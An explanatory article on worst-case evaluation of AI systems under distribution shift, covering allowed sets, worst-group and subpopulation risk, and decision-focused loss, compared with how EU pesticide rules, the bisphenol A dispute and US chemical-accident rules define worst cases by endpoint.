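# Choosing worst-case test data for judging how robust an AI system is

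## What a worst-case test is and what has to be decided

A worst-case test measures how an AI system performs under the least favourable conditions that the evaluator considers possible. It supplements the usual method of running the system on a fixed set of cases and reporting the average result. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace one main line of the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

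### Why one average is weak evidence

Researchers have studied what happens to AI systems after testing most closely in medicine. Even there, the usual evidence is still one overall score on a held-out test set (data the developers kept out of training), according to *RISED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI before hospitals use it. That score depends on the test cases as well as the system, and the next hospital will use the same system on different cases.

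*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) uses invented numbers to show how the mix of cases alone can change a model's overall accuracy. The model is right on 90% of cases in one group and 60% in another. With equal numbers from each group, it is right 75% of the time. If three quarters of the cases come from the harder group, that falls to 67.5%, even though the model and its accuracy on each group are unchanged.

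Real changes are messier, and their effect on scores is hard to predict. In *Auto-MD-bench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents build medical prediction models, then scored some of those models on patients from another hospital, another study or a later period. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, models tested on patients from a new hospital reached only 41% to 63% of the score that the same agents' models reached without the change. Giving the agents 500 labelled patients from the new hospital did not reliably help (34% to 67%). For deaths in intensive care, moving to new hospitals barely lowered scores. Zhou and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to measure the effect of such changes separately, because they cannot infer it from the main score.

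### Loss, distribution and allowed set

In machine learning, evaluators score each of a system's outputs with a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. An evaluator can also weight some errors more heavily, for example by counting a missed cancer twenty times as much as a false alarm.

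Chemical regulators use a related term, endpoint, for the specific effect or quantity by which they measure harm, such as the concentration of a pesticide in soil water. The machine-learning counterpart is the loss. For a diagnostic system, the endpoint might be the rate of missed diagnoses. The choice of endpoint can determine whether a test detects harm. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, includes a model that researchers moved from a standard dataset to a group of older trauma patients. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, barely changed (85% and 86%), but its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70%. An evaluator who measured only missed cases would have overlooked a fivefold increase in the rate of false alarms.

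The test distribution is the mix of cases on which the evaluator tests the system, together with their frequencies: so many X-rays from people over sixty, so many from portable machines, and so on. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix that developers used to build or test a system and the mix that it meets in use. Nobody knows the future mix exactly, so the evaluator has to name a collection of mixes that count as possible. That collection is the allowed set. (Researchers also write "uncertainty set" or "ambiguity set" for the same thing.)

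With these pieces the central quantity takes one line. For a system $f$, an allowed set $\mathcal{Q}$ and a loss $\ell$, the worst-case risk is

$$R(f) = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\,[\,\ell(f(x), y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct answer, $f(x)$ is the system's answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The formula defines the system's worst-case risk as its highest average loss under any mix of cases in the allowed set. In principle, you could compute it by working out the average loss for every mix in the set and taking the largest.

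Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train a model to make this quantity as small as possible. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, estimate it for a fixed model. Testing is the second kind of problem, which is easier because only the mix varies.

### Two groups, three answers

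Suppose a system serves two groups of people. Group A makes up 90% of cases, and the system errs on 5% of them. Group B makes up the other 10%, and the system errs on 30% of them. An ordinary test would measure the average error rate, which is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%.

If the evaluator allows for B growing to as much as 30% of cases, the worst allowed mix has B at exactly 30%, and the worst-case risk is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% = 12.5%. If the evaluator thinks that some clinic might see only group B, the worst-case risk is 30%. All three calculations use the same system and differ only in the allowed set.

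The average of 7.5% is also compatible with very different systems, as a comparison with two others shows.

| System | Errors in A | Errors in B | B stays at 10% | B up to 30% | Any mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| The example above | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 30% |
| Lopsided | 2% | 57% | 7.5% | 18.5% | 57% |

In the last column, the worst-case risk is the error rate of the worse group. Sagawa and colleagues rely on a more general result. For any number of groups, if every mix of them is allowed, the worst-case risk equals the loss of the worst single group, because an average can never exceed the largest number in it. This is why machine-learning papers so often report "worst-group accuracy", which can be far below average accuracy. On a set of bird photographs that Sagawa and colleagues pasted onto water or land backgrounds, a conventionally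 trained model was right 97.3% of the time on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

This arithmetic assumes that the error rate within each group stays the same. But group B could contain different people next year, and the error rate could then exceed 30%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested an equivalent shift on the same bird photographs by changing which species made up the minority group. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most of the existing training methods in the comparison. An allowed set that contains every mix of the groups can therefore still be too small.

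### Severity

Severity is how far into unfavourable conditions a test goes. Evaluators state it as a percentile, a minimum group size or a distance from the original data. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) use group size in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. They take the highest average loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the data. A subpopulation here is a part of the data defined by features the evaluator chooses, such as age or hospital.

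The two-group example fits this scheme if group membership is the only feature. If α is one third, the worst subpopulation contains all of B, which is 10% of the data, and enough of A to bring the total to a third. B makes up 30% of this subpopulation, so the error rate is 12.5%, as before. If α is 10%, the worst subpopulation is just B, and the error rate is 30%. Setting a maximum share for B and setting a minimum size for the subpopulation are therefore two ways to specify the same severity.

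An evaluator can also start with the highest acceptable error rate and calculate how small a subpopulation can get before the system exceeds it. In the example, a limit of 10% gives a threshold of half of all cases, because half the data with all of B included has an error rate of exactly 10%. Li and colleagues call this threshold a certificate of robustness. A smaller threshold indicates a more robust system. One half is a poor result because the system can exceed the limit on a subpopulation only slightly smaller than half of the test data.

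### Worst input, worst subpopulation, worst distribution

To find a worst input, the evaluator takes a single case and looks for the permitted change that does the most damage. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes a test of this kind in which the permitted change is shear, a slanting of the picture. With the slant limited to 0.1 on the test's scale, a verification procedure proved for 76 of 100 images that no permitted slant would change the classifier's correct answer. Doubling the limit to 0.2 reduced this to 4 images. Some of the other 96 may have gone unproven only because the procedure reached its 20-minute time limit. A worst-input test depends on a limit on the permitted change, because a large enough change can turn any picture into a picture of something else.

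A worst subpopulation, by contrast, consists of unaltered cases. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, and it was right on 87% of 22,281 test images. They split the images by recorded features such as age, sex, race and the angle of the X-ray, and found accuracies between 80% and 94% across these groups. An algorithm then formed 15 groups from the classifier's predictions and from image features that a second neural network had extracted. In one of these groups, accuracy was 61%. The classifier had called almost every image in that group positive, including 98% of those without an enlarged heart.

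When the worst case is a distribution, the evaluator considers a whole mix of cases and can let one part of it vary while holding the rest fixed. Subbaswamy and colleagues did this with a model for diagnosing sepsis. Doctors at one hospital ordered laboratory tests for 11% of emergency patients, while doctors at a second hospital with similar patients ordered them for 23%. That difference might make a model that relies on test results less accurate, so the evaluators looked for the least favourable pattern of test ordering while holding the patients' demographics and rate of disease fixed. When they let the patient population shift as well, the worst mix had a quite different age profile, so the test would have measured the effect of patients' ages instead of doctors' habits. Even doubling the ordering rate reduced the model's accuracy only a little.

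Mathematically the categories overlap, since a subpopulation is a test distribution that gives some cases no weight. Inputs and distributions differ more in practice. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) treats the two as complementary, since one can change a patient's record and observe a single prediction, or make the whole population older and observe overall performance. Kuhn and colleagues give a reason not to rely on worst inputs alone: a method that treats every possibility in its set alike, however rare, can be too cautious to be useful. Performance on a worst-case distribution is still an average, so a rare disaster counts only as often as the allowed set of distributions lets it occur.

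### The four decisions

Whichever kind of worst case the evaluator is after, there are four things to settle, and the order matters.

The first decision is which harm to test for, because every later decision has to be stated in terms of that harm. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the European Union, requires in its *Protocols for the development of the guidance on the risk assessment* that the endpoint for soil animals use the same type of concentration, over the same duration, as the estimate of exposure. In AI, the choice of harm can change which conditions are worst. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) describes an emergency room where the mix of patients that is hardest to make predictions for is not the one that makes a scarce treatment hardest to allocate.

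Evaluators next choose the allowed set and its severity, then decide how to search it for the worst case. With two groups, simple arithmetic is enough, but real data have far too many possible mixes to try one by one, so evaluators reweight the cases they have, or change and simulate inputs. A search that misses the worst mix underestimates the worst-case loss, so a reassuring result may mean only that the search was weak. Finally, evaluators decide how to check that the worst case is real, because a search for high losses will also find mislabelled cases, flukes of small samples and conditions that could never occur.

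Pesticide regulation is a useful comparison because its rules put such choices in writing. For pesticides in soil, EFSA (2017) specifies the quantity to estimate, the fields that count and the severity (the 90th percentile of concentration). It also provides scenarios, each a fully specified set of soil and climate conditions, with separate scenarios for total soil and for the water in its pores. The comparison does not extend to reuse, because one soil scenario serves for many substances, whereas an evaluator of AI can run a new search for each system. Tiktak, Egsmose and Klein, in *European scenarios for exposure of soil organisms to pesticides*, therefore had to allow for the chance that a scenario severe enough for one pesticide is too mild for another.

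## How the worst case in chemical regulation changes with the effect measured

When a farmer sprays a field, some of the pesticide sticks to the soil and some dissolves in the pore water, the water between the soil grains. Regulators can therefore measure contamination in two ways. The concentration in total soil is the weight of all the pesticide, stuck or dissolved, per kilogram of dry soil. The concentration in pore water is the weight of dissolved pesticide per litre of pore water. EFSA keeps separate scenarios for the two because soils with a high concentration by one measure usually have a low concentration by the other.

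### Six soils for two measures

The European Union groups its members into three zones for pesticide approval. EFSA's 2017 guidance contains six predefined scenarios, one per zone for each of the two measures. Each scenario is a real location covering one square kilometre on a map of European soils.

| Zone | Measure | Country | Organic matter | Density (kg/L) | Mean temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
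| North | Total soil | Estonia | 22.0% | 0.707 | 5.7 °C |
| North | Pore water | Denmark | 2.5% | 1.371 | 8.0 °C |
| Centre | Total soil | Poland | 12.2% | 0.934 | 7.4 °C |
| Centre | Pore water | Austria | 1.8% | 1.432 | 9.3 °C |
| South | Total soil | France | 7.0% | 1.117 | 10.2 °C |
| South | Pore water | Spain | 1.0% | 1.521 | 15.4 °C |

To choose these locations, EFSA ran a simple model of 19 substances across the farmland of each zone and kept the places that ranked close to the same high percentile for every substance. It then picked the candidate with the most typical properties. The six soils are therefore unfavourable, but not the most extreme.

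In every zone, the worst-case soil for total concentration is colder than the worst-case soil for pore water and contains about seven to nine times as much organic matter (the decayed remains of plants and animals). Organic matter explains most of the difference between the two sets, because it is light and pesticides bind to it.

EFSA calculates the density $\rho$ of a soil, in kilograms per cubic metre, from its fraction of organic matter $f$ alone:

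$$\rho = 1800 + 1236f - 2910\sqrt{f}$$

This gives 707 for the Estonian soil and 1,371 for the Danish soil. The top five centimetres of an Estonian field therefore weigh about half as much as those of a Danish one, so the same dose of pesticide produces nearly twice the concentration.

Chemists use a sorption coefficient $K$, in litres per kilogram, to describe how strongly a substance binds to organic matter. If $K$ is 1,000, a kilogram of organic matter holds as much pesticide as 1,000 litres of the surrounding water. Bound pesticide still counts towards the total, but it is no longer in the pore water.

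### The reversal in numbers

Two equations in the appendix to EFSA's guidance are enough to compare the soils. The first gives the concentration in total soil just after spraying, $C_T$, and the second converts it to the concentration in pore water, $C_L$:

$$C_T = \frac{A}{\rho z} \qquad\qquad C_L = \frac{C_T}{\theta/\rho + fK}$$

Here $A$ is the dose per unit area, $z$ is the depth of soil the pesticide is mixed into, $\theta$ is the fraction of the soil's volume that is water, and $\rho$ is now in kilograms per litre.

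A dose of 1 kg per hectare is 1 mg per square decimetre. Freshly mixed into the top 5 cm (0.5 decimetres), it gives a total concentration of 1 / (0.707 × 0.5), or about 2.8 mg/kg, in the Estonian soil and about 1.5 mg/kg in the Danish soil. Estonia is the worse case by this measure.

Suppose that $K$ is 1,000 L/kg. The Estonian soil is 24.4% water by volume, so the second equation divides 2.8 by 0.244/0.707 + 0.22 × 1,000, or about 220, which gives 0.013 mg per litre of pore water. The Danish soil, with 34.9% water and far less organic matter, has a divisor of only about 25, which gives 0.058 mg/L. The pesticide concentration in the Danish pore water is more than four times that in the Estonian, although the Danish soil contains about half as much pesticide per kilogram.

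The same calculation for all six soils, with three values of $K$, gives the following results.

| Soil | Total soil (mg/kg) | Pore water, K = 0 (mg/L) | Pore water, K = 10 (mg/L) | Pore water, K = 1,000 (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2.8 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 0.013 |
| Denmark | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 0.058 |
| Poland | 2.1 | 8.2 | 1.4 | 0.018 |
| Austria | 1.4 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 0.077 |
| France | 1.8 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 0.025 |
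| Spain | 1.3 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 0.13 |

The order does not flip in the $K = 0$ column, which describes a substance that does not bind to organic matter. Density cancels out of the calculation, so only the amount of water the soil holds matters. The Estonian and Polish soils are coarse and hold less water, so the same amount of pesticide is more concentrated in that water. The French and Spanish soils hold equal amounts of water, so they tie.

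For Estonia and Denmark, the order of the two soils reverses once the binding coefficient $K$ exceeds about 0.87 L/kg, which is very weak binding. *Practical examples on how the EFSA Guidance Document for predicting environmental concentrations* (Egsmose, Klein and Tiktak, 2015), presented at a workshop on soil, uses coefficients of 10 and 1,000 in its worked examples. A regulator who knew only the measure could usually guess which soil was worse, but would need to know the substance to be sure.

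Some substances complicate the choice further because their binding depends on the soil's acidity. In one worked example, a weak acid binds less in more alkaline soil, leaving much more of it in the pore water. The worst location for such a substance depends on acidity, which the six predefined soils do not represent. EFSA does not allow applicants to use those soils for it and requires them to calculate concentrations across the actual area of the crop.

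### Decay, build-up and ploughing

The calculation so far covers a single dose and leaves out decay and residue from earlier years, both of which EFSA's model includes. If a fraction $X$ of each dose survives until the next annual spraying, the residue just before spraying eventually settles at $X + X^2 + X^3 + \dots$, which equals $X/(1-X)$ doses. This is one full dose if half survives each year, and four doses if four fifths survive.

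Pesticides break down more slowly in cold soil, and rain washes them out more slowly where organic matter holds them. Build-up therefore adds proportionally more pesticide to the Estonian soil than to the Danish one. This widens the gap between the two soils' concentrations in total soil and narrows the gap in pore water.

Published results still show the worst case reversing between total soil and pore water. Egsmose and colleagues give predicted concentrations for an earlier set of six soils. From North to South, the prediction falls from 1.0 to 0.6 mg/kg in total soil but rises from 0.23 to 0.32 mg/L in pore water. Tiktak and colleagues describe the same opposing trends and attribute them to organic matter.

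That earlier set also shows how much the worst case depends on the model used to find it. Its northern soil for total concentration had 12% organic matter, compared with 22% in the 2017 version. Between the two versions, EFSA added leaching (the washing of pesticide down through the soil) to the model, combined annual crops with permanent ones such as orchards, and repeated the selection. The northern soil for pore-water concentration hardly changed, from 2.2% to 2.5%.

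A soil endpoint also needs a depth and a period of time. EFSA's guidance allows for concentrations averaged over depths from the top 1 cm to the top 20 cm, and for either the peak or an average over 7 to 56 days. The choice of depth can change which farming practice is worst. Ploughing mixes the top 20 cm, so it doesn't change the average over that layer. But it dilutes the pesticide in the top 5 cm, so the average over 5 cm will be higher in unploughed fields if the pesticide lasts from one year to the next.

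EFSA expects its method to underestimate those shallow concentrations, because it applies the rules for ploughed land to unploughed land too. EFSA says it did not write separate rules because applications for approval do not state whether the farmer will plough, and because unploughed land made up no more than 7% of arable land in the 15 countries with figures.

Changing the unit of measurement can also stop a soil from being the worst case. Older toxicity studies often report only the dose applied, in kilograms per hectare. To compare with them, EFSA multiplies the concentration in the top 20 cm by the soil's density, which converts it back to an amount per hectare. For a fresh dose, density then cancels out, so the Estonian soil is no worse than the Danish one. EFSA does not allow the predefined soils in this calculation because they would introduce an inappropriate density.

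### Which concentration harms soil animals

An earthworm absorbs dissolved chemicals through its moist skin and also swallows soil. Other soil animals eat fungi, dead leaves or each other. *Protocols for the development of the guidance on the risk assessment*, which EFSA published in July 2026, lists two routes of exposure for soil organisms, contact and diet, and four places where they can be exposed to a pesticide: total soil, pore water, plant litter and organic matter in the soil. The concentration in pore water is the natural measure for an animal that takes up most of its dose through its skin, but for one that eats contaminated material, the concentration in that material matters more.

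Ockleford, Adriaanse and colleagues (2017), in *Scientific Opinion addressing the state of the science on risk assessment*, review for EFSA the standard tests of pesticides on soil organisms. Laboratories expose an earthworm, a springtail (a tiny wingless relative of insects) and a predatory mite to contaminated soil, and measure how fast soil microbes convert nitrogen. The review concludes that these tests, with a properly calibrated safety margin, might cover the range of sensitivity among soil species, except for some animals that take in the pesticide through food or litter. It therefore recommends feeding the mites contaminated prey and adding a test on isopods, the group that includes woodlice.

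The exposure models cannot simulate litter, so EFSA suggests treating it, if necessary, as soil made entirely of organic matter, with a density of 0.126 kg/L. In the earlier example, spreading the same dose through 5 cm of litter gives a concentration of about 16 mg/kg, more than five times that in the Estonian soil.

However, applicants currently have to report only the concentration in total soil, normally averaged over the top 5 cm. This is because the EU's principles for evaluating pesticides express harmful concentrations in milligrams per kilogram of dry soil, and exposure estimates have to match. EFSA included pore water in its 2017 guidance in case that changed. For now, assessors may need pore-water concentrations only as a stand-in for puddles that birds and mammals drink from.

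Suppose earthworms respond only to dissolved pesticide, and a laboratory finds that harm starts at 4 mg/kg in a test soil with 10% organic matter. With $K$ at 1,000, the pore water in that soil contained about 0.04 mg/L. The total concentration is below 4 mg/kg in both the Estonian and the Danish fields, so an assessor who compared totals would predict no harm in either. But the Danish pore water contains 0.058 mg/L, which is above the level that harmed the worms.

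Real assessments add a safety margin that might cover a gap of this size. But according to Ockleford and colleagues, regulators had not properly calibrated the current margins when they wrote them into law. Commenters in an earlier EFSA consultation had asked for guidance on bioavailability (how much of a substance an organism can take up) and for a more standardised test design, including the share of peat in the test soil.

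The 2017 exposure guidance still has no formal status in EU regulation, according to EFSA's July 2026 protocols for developing new guidance on soil organisms, other arthropods and wild plants. When it wrote the exposure guidance, EFSA noted that there were no rules yet on when to use each type of concentration. So the EU has a detailed method for finding the worst soil under either measure, but assessors routinely use only the measure for total soil.

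### Choosing among several effects of one substance

In the soil case, regulators compare places. When they set a limit for human exposure, they also have to compare effects, since one substance may damage the liver at one dose and fertility at another. Toxicologists call the effect used to set the limit the critical effect.

*Exposure Guideline Derivation*, a chapter by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency on safe levels after contamination, describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually sets exposure limits. For effects other than cancer, the EPA typically bases the limit on the relevant effect that occurs at the lowest dose. A limit that prevents this effect should also prevent effects that occur only at higher doses. For cancer, the EPA usually estimates how lifetime risk rises with dose instead.

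Toxicologists used to estimate the dose at which an effect occurs from the highest dose in a study that produced no detectable harm. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) explains that a small or insensitive study may miss real harm, so weak studies tend to produce higher "safe" doses.

EFSA and EPA prefer the benchmark dose. The toxicologist chooses a small but biologically relevant change in the response, fits a curve to the responses at all the doses in the study, and reads off the dose that would cause that change. The starting point for a limit is the lower end of the uncertainty range around that dose, so weak data lower the limit instead of raising it.

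The lowest starting point may therefore belong to the effect with the poorest data. Suppose that liver damage has a benchmark dose of 10 mg/kg per day, with a range of 8 to 13, while an effect on the thyroid has a benchmark dose of 20, with a range of 3 to 130. The thyroid effect has the lower starting point, 3 against 8, even though its benchmark dose is twice that for liver damage. More and colleagues use the ratio between the upper and lower ends of the range to measure this uncertainty. They also say that toxicologists should not choose a critical effect on statistics alone, and must judge whether it matters for human health.

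After choosing the starting point, regulators divide it by uncertainty factors, usually 3 or 10 each. These account for things such as differences between animals and people, differences among people, and the use of short studies. EPA's combined factor ranges from 10 to 3,000. One of the factors applies when nobody has studied an effect that toxicologists know or suspect could occur, because the lowest dose on record reflects only the effects that someone has measured.

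### The dispute over bisphenol A

Small amounts of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and can linings, pass into food. In April 2023 EFSA lowered the tolerable daily intake of bisphenol A, the amount a person can take in every day for life without appreciable risk, to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. The temporary limit set in 2015 was 4 micrograms per kilogram, 20,000 times as high.

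The critical effect was an increase in the share of T-helper 17 cells, a type of white blood cell, in mice. EFSA's experts converted the result to an equivalent human dose of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram per day and divided it by 50. That 50 included an additional factor of 2 because the experts thought it more likely than not, with a probability between 57% and 73%, that some other effect had an even lower benchmark dose than the critical effect.

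Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) disagreed and proposed a limit of 200 nanograms, a thousand times higher than EFSA's, based on reduced sperm counts in rodents. Its main objection was that a change in the share of these cells is an intermediate step, and nobody had shown that it made the animals or people ill. It also objected to how EFSA had selected studies and handled uncertainty. The European Medicines Agency, which regulates drugs, also disputed the link between the cells and disease.

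EFSA answered that these cells take part in allergic inflammation and autoimmune disease, so an increase could plausibly lead to harm. By this reasoning, a regulator that waits for proof of illness will set its limit too late. The BfR holds that a measurable biological change is not in itself a harm, and that a limit based on one can be far stricter than the evidence of harm supports.

The choice affects whether estimated exposure exceeds the limit. EFSA's 2015 estimates of what Europeans take in from food are roughly 100 to 1,000 times its new limit, but would be around or below the BfR's.

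Both bodies were looking for a sensitive effect, but they disagreed about which effects were eligible. The rule of taking the lowest dose cannot settle that. It works well when everyone agrees that each effect considered is a harm. When some are only early signs of possible harm, including one can lower the limit a thousandfold, so the choice of effects matters more than the calculation that follows.

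### The American rule for accidental releases

US rules on chemical accidents use a different kind of endpoint, based on how far from the site a release can do specified damage. eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), part 68 of title 40 of the federal regulations, apply to sites that hold more than a threshold quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances. The owner has to identify a worst-case release, which the rules define as the release of the largest quantity from a failed vessel or pipe that results in the greatest distance to an endpoint.

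For a toxic substance, the endpoint is the concentration in air that the rule lists for that substance. For a flammable one, the rule lists three endpoints: a rise in air pressure of 1 pound per square inch from an explosion, heat of 5 kilowatts per square metre for 40 seconds, and the lowest concentration at which the gas can burn. For the worst case, the owner must assume that the vapour explodes, so the pressure endpoint applies.

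The rule also fixes most of the conditions:

- Wind blows at 1.5 metres per second in very stable air (class F). The owner may use milder values only if local records show that they held at all times over the previous three years.
- A toxic release happens at ground level, at the highest daily temperature of the previous three years. An owner who uses EPA's guidance for the calculation may assume 25 °C instead.
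- A toxic gas escapes completely within 10 minutes, while a toxic liquid spills at once and spreads into a pool 1 cm deep.
- The owner may count passive protection, such as a wall around a tank, if it would survive the accident. Alarms and other systems that need power or a human response do not count.

SCDHEC's *Offsite Consequences of Accidental Releases*, a page from South Carolina's health and environment agency, describes class F as night-time weather. The hottest moment in three years almost certainly occurred during the day. If the owner uses the local record temperature, the rule combines night air with daytime heat, which can be worse than any real hour at the site. An evaluator who sets each condition to its own worst value will often get a combination like this. The result is cautious and easy to check, but somewhat less realistic.

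Sites with both toxic and flammable substances generally have to report a separate worst case for each type, because a chlorine cloud and a propane explosion do different damage over different distances. For each of the lowest-risk processes, EPA asks for only one worst case. To qualify, a process must have a worst-case distance shorter than the distance to the nearest place open to the public, and no accident in the past five years that caused off-site death, injury or environmental restoration work. The owner must also have coordinated emergency procedures with local responders. The choice of endpoint affects the worst-case distance, so it helps determine how much regulation a site faces.

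A smaller tank can produce the worst case, even though the definition refers to the "largest quantity". EPA's *Worst-case release from smaller process with larger distance to endpoint* explains that a smaller amount can reach farther if the site keeps it at higher temperature or pressure, or nearer the boundary. EPA's *Does the distance to endpoint start at the process or stationary source* explains that the distance beyond the boundary is what counts. For example, suppose vapour from a large tank 800 metres inside the boundary would travel 1,500 metres, and vapour from a small tank 100 metres inside would travel 1,000 metres. The large tank's vapour would reach 700 metres past the boundary and the small tank's would reach 900, so the small tank is the worst case.

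These provisions were in force on 4 June 2026, but EPA is revising other parts of the rule. In February 2026 it proposed to withdraw or reduce many requirements it added in 2024. The main changes listed in *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, concern matters such as audits, safer technology and public information, and none alters the endpoints or the prescribed weather. EPA expected to publish the final version in late 2026, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026).

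Since the rule ranks releases by distance, a cloud that drifts a long way over empty fields outranks one that stops sooner but covers a school. To address this, EPA requires owners to add another worst case if a release from elsewhere on the site could affect different public places. Owners must also estimate how many people live within the worst-case distance and note any schools, hospitals and prisons there, but only after they have used distance to choose which release to report.

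## How the worst test data for an AI system change with the metric

An AI system's worst cases can depend on the loss, just as a pesticide's worst soil can depend on whether its concentration is measured in total soil or in pore water. The earlier system errs on 5% of cases in group A and 30% in group B. Suppose missed diagnoses make up 4% of all cases in A and 2% in B, and false alarms make up 1% in A and 28% in B. The worst mix is then all B if every error counts equally, but all A if only missed diagnoses count.

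An evaluator can also count both errors but give a missed case $w$ times the weight of a false alarm. The weighted error total per hundred people is then $4w + 1$ for A and $2w + 28$ for B. The two are equal when $w$ is 13.5. With a weight of 10, B is the worst case (48 against 41), and with a weight of 20, A is (81 against 68).

### When people compete for a scarce resource

In that example, one person's loss does not depend on anyone else's. Ren and colleagues study a harder setting, in which a decision maker uses predictions to allocate something scarce. In their emergency-room example, the patients whose outcomes are hardest to predict almost never need the scarce treatment, so almost any decision about them would be fine. The difficult decisions are about patients whose outcomes are easier to predict but whose needs vary widely.

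To capture this, Ren and colleagues use a decision loss, which measures regret: how much better the allocation would have been if the decision maker had known the truth. In its simplest form it is

$$DL(Y, \hat{Y}) = f(Z^*(Y),\, Y) - f(Z^*(\hat{Y}),\, Y)$$

Here $Y$ is the true outcomes for a group of people and $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted outcomes. $Z^*(Y)$ is the allocation that would be best if the decision maker knew $Y$, $Z^*(\hat{Y})$ is the allocation that looks best given the predictions, and $f$ is the actual benefit of an allocation.

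Suppose two people apply for one training place meant for the unemployed, and the model scores every unemployed person as probably employed and every employed person as probably unemployed. If both applicants are unemployed or both are employed, the choice between them makes no difference and the regret is zero. If only one is unemployed, the model picks the wrong applicant and the regret is 1. When a share $q$ of applicants is unemployed, such a mixed pair has probability $2q(1-q)$. The average regret is therefore 0.5 when half the applicants are unemployed, 0.18 when 90% are, and zero when all are. The error rate is 100% in every case, so a search that maximises it cannot identify the mix that does the most harm.

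### How the search works

Applicants do not arrive independently. One patient with a respiratory illness makes it more likely that others will come in the same day. Ren and colleagues therefore let the data shift at two levels. At the upper level, some situations, such as certain days at a hospital, can become more common. At the lower level, some kinds of people can become more common within each situation. Separate limits control how far each level can move from the observed data.

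With an ordinary loss, each person adds a fixed amount to the average, so standard reweighting methods can move weight towards the people with the highest losses. With regret, one person's effect depends on who else applies. The formula for two applicants multiplies two shares. For groups of 40, the average regret sums over every possible group, and each term multiplies 40 weights. A function like this can have many local peaks, and no known method finds the highest one efficiently in general.

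Ren and colleagues prove that after they subtract a constant from the loss, the problem within each situation has diminishing returns: extra weight on one person adds less as the weight on others grows. That makes it suitable for an approximate method called Frank–Wolfe, which starts from the observed data and repeats three steps:

1. Draw many groups of people using the current weights, and compute the regret for each group.
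2. Estimate how much the average regret would change if each person had slightly more weight.
3. Find the permitted weights that would raise regret most if those estimates held everywhere, and move part of the way towards them.

The main experiments used 15 rounds with 35,000 groups in each. Choosing the weights on the situations themselves is much easier once the weights within each situation are settled.

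The method does not always find the true worst case. On groups of eight people, which are small enough for a general-purpose solver, it reached more than 60% of the solver's value in every comparison and more than 80% in most.

### Results on US census data

Ren and colleagues used census data to predict whether a person is employed, whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and how much they earn in dollars. They imagined a policymaker who uses the predictions to direct limited help to people who are unemployed or poor. They treated each of the 50 US states as one situation.

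For every state and task they trained two models, one with a standard loss and one with a loss based on the allocation itself. They then searched for the worst mix of people in each state under five losses. With 300 models, 50 states and five losses, this comes to 75,000 worst-case distributions, or 25,000 per task. (The paper's main text gives 75,000 for each task, which does not fit its own count of models.)

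Some of the losses score each person separately. These are the misclassification rate and cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, and, for incomes in dollars, squared error. The others score the allocation:

- **Top-k:** the policymaker can help a fixed number of people, and the loss reflects how many people in need miss out as a result of bad predictions.
- **Knapsack:** this is the same, except that people cost different amounts to help. The cost rises with years of education, to favour people with less schooling.
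- **Fairness:** the loss measures how unequally the policymaker reaches people in need across racial groups.
- **Utility:** the policymaker hands out money, which does more good for people with low incomes. This loss applies only to incomes in dollars.

Ren and colleagues then scored each worst mix under the other losses. The table shows each mix's average top-k loss as a share of the highest top-k loss the search found.

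| Mix chosen as worst for | Employment, standard training | Income over $50,000, standard training | Employment, allocation training | Income over $50,000, allocation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Knapsack | 93% | 91% | 77% | 93% |
| Fairness | 67% | 78% | 9% | 47% |
| Cross-entropy | 68% | 85% | 10% | 45% |
| Misclassification rate | 11% | 14% | 33% | 24% |

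The paper's headline result is the 14% figure for income. An evaluator who searched for the mix with the most wrong answers and then measured the harm to the allocation would have found about a seventh of the harm that another permitted mix could cause. The true share may be lower, since the search for the worst top-k loss may not have found the maximum.

Cross-entropy also scores people one at a time, but it did far better on the same models, at 85%. Scoring people individually therefore does not fully explain why a metric misses the worst case for a decision. Cross-entropy is still not a safe substitute, because it reached only 10% for the employment models trained on the allocation. The search used a rescaled version of cross-entropy, which may explain some of its difference from the misclassification rate.

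Plots of individual states show that each loss gives the most weight to different people. For cross-entropy, they are people about whom the model is confidently wrong, and for squared error, people whose predicted income is furthest from their real income. The fairness loss gives the most weight to two groups that the model scores as likely to be unemployed: non-white people who are unemployed and white people who have jobs. Together, these groups lead the policymaker to help many non-white people in need but give places meant for white people in need to white people who have jobs. The model is right about the non-white group, so a search for its errors would have missed that group.

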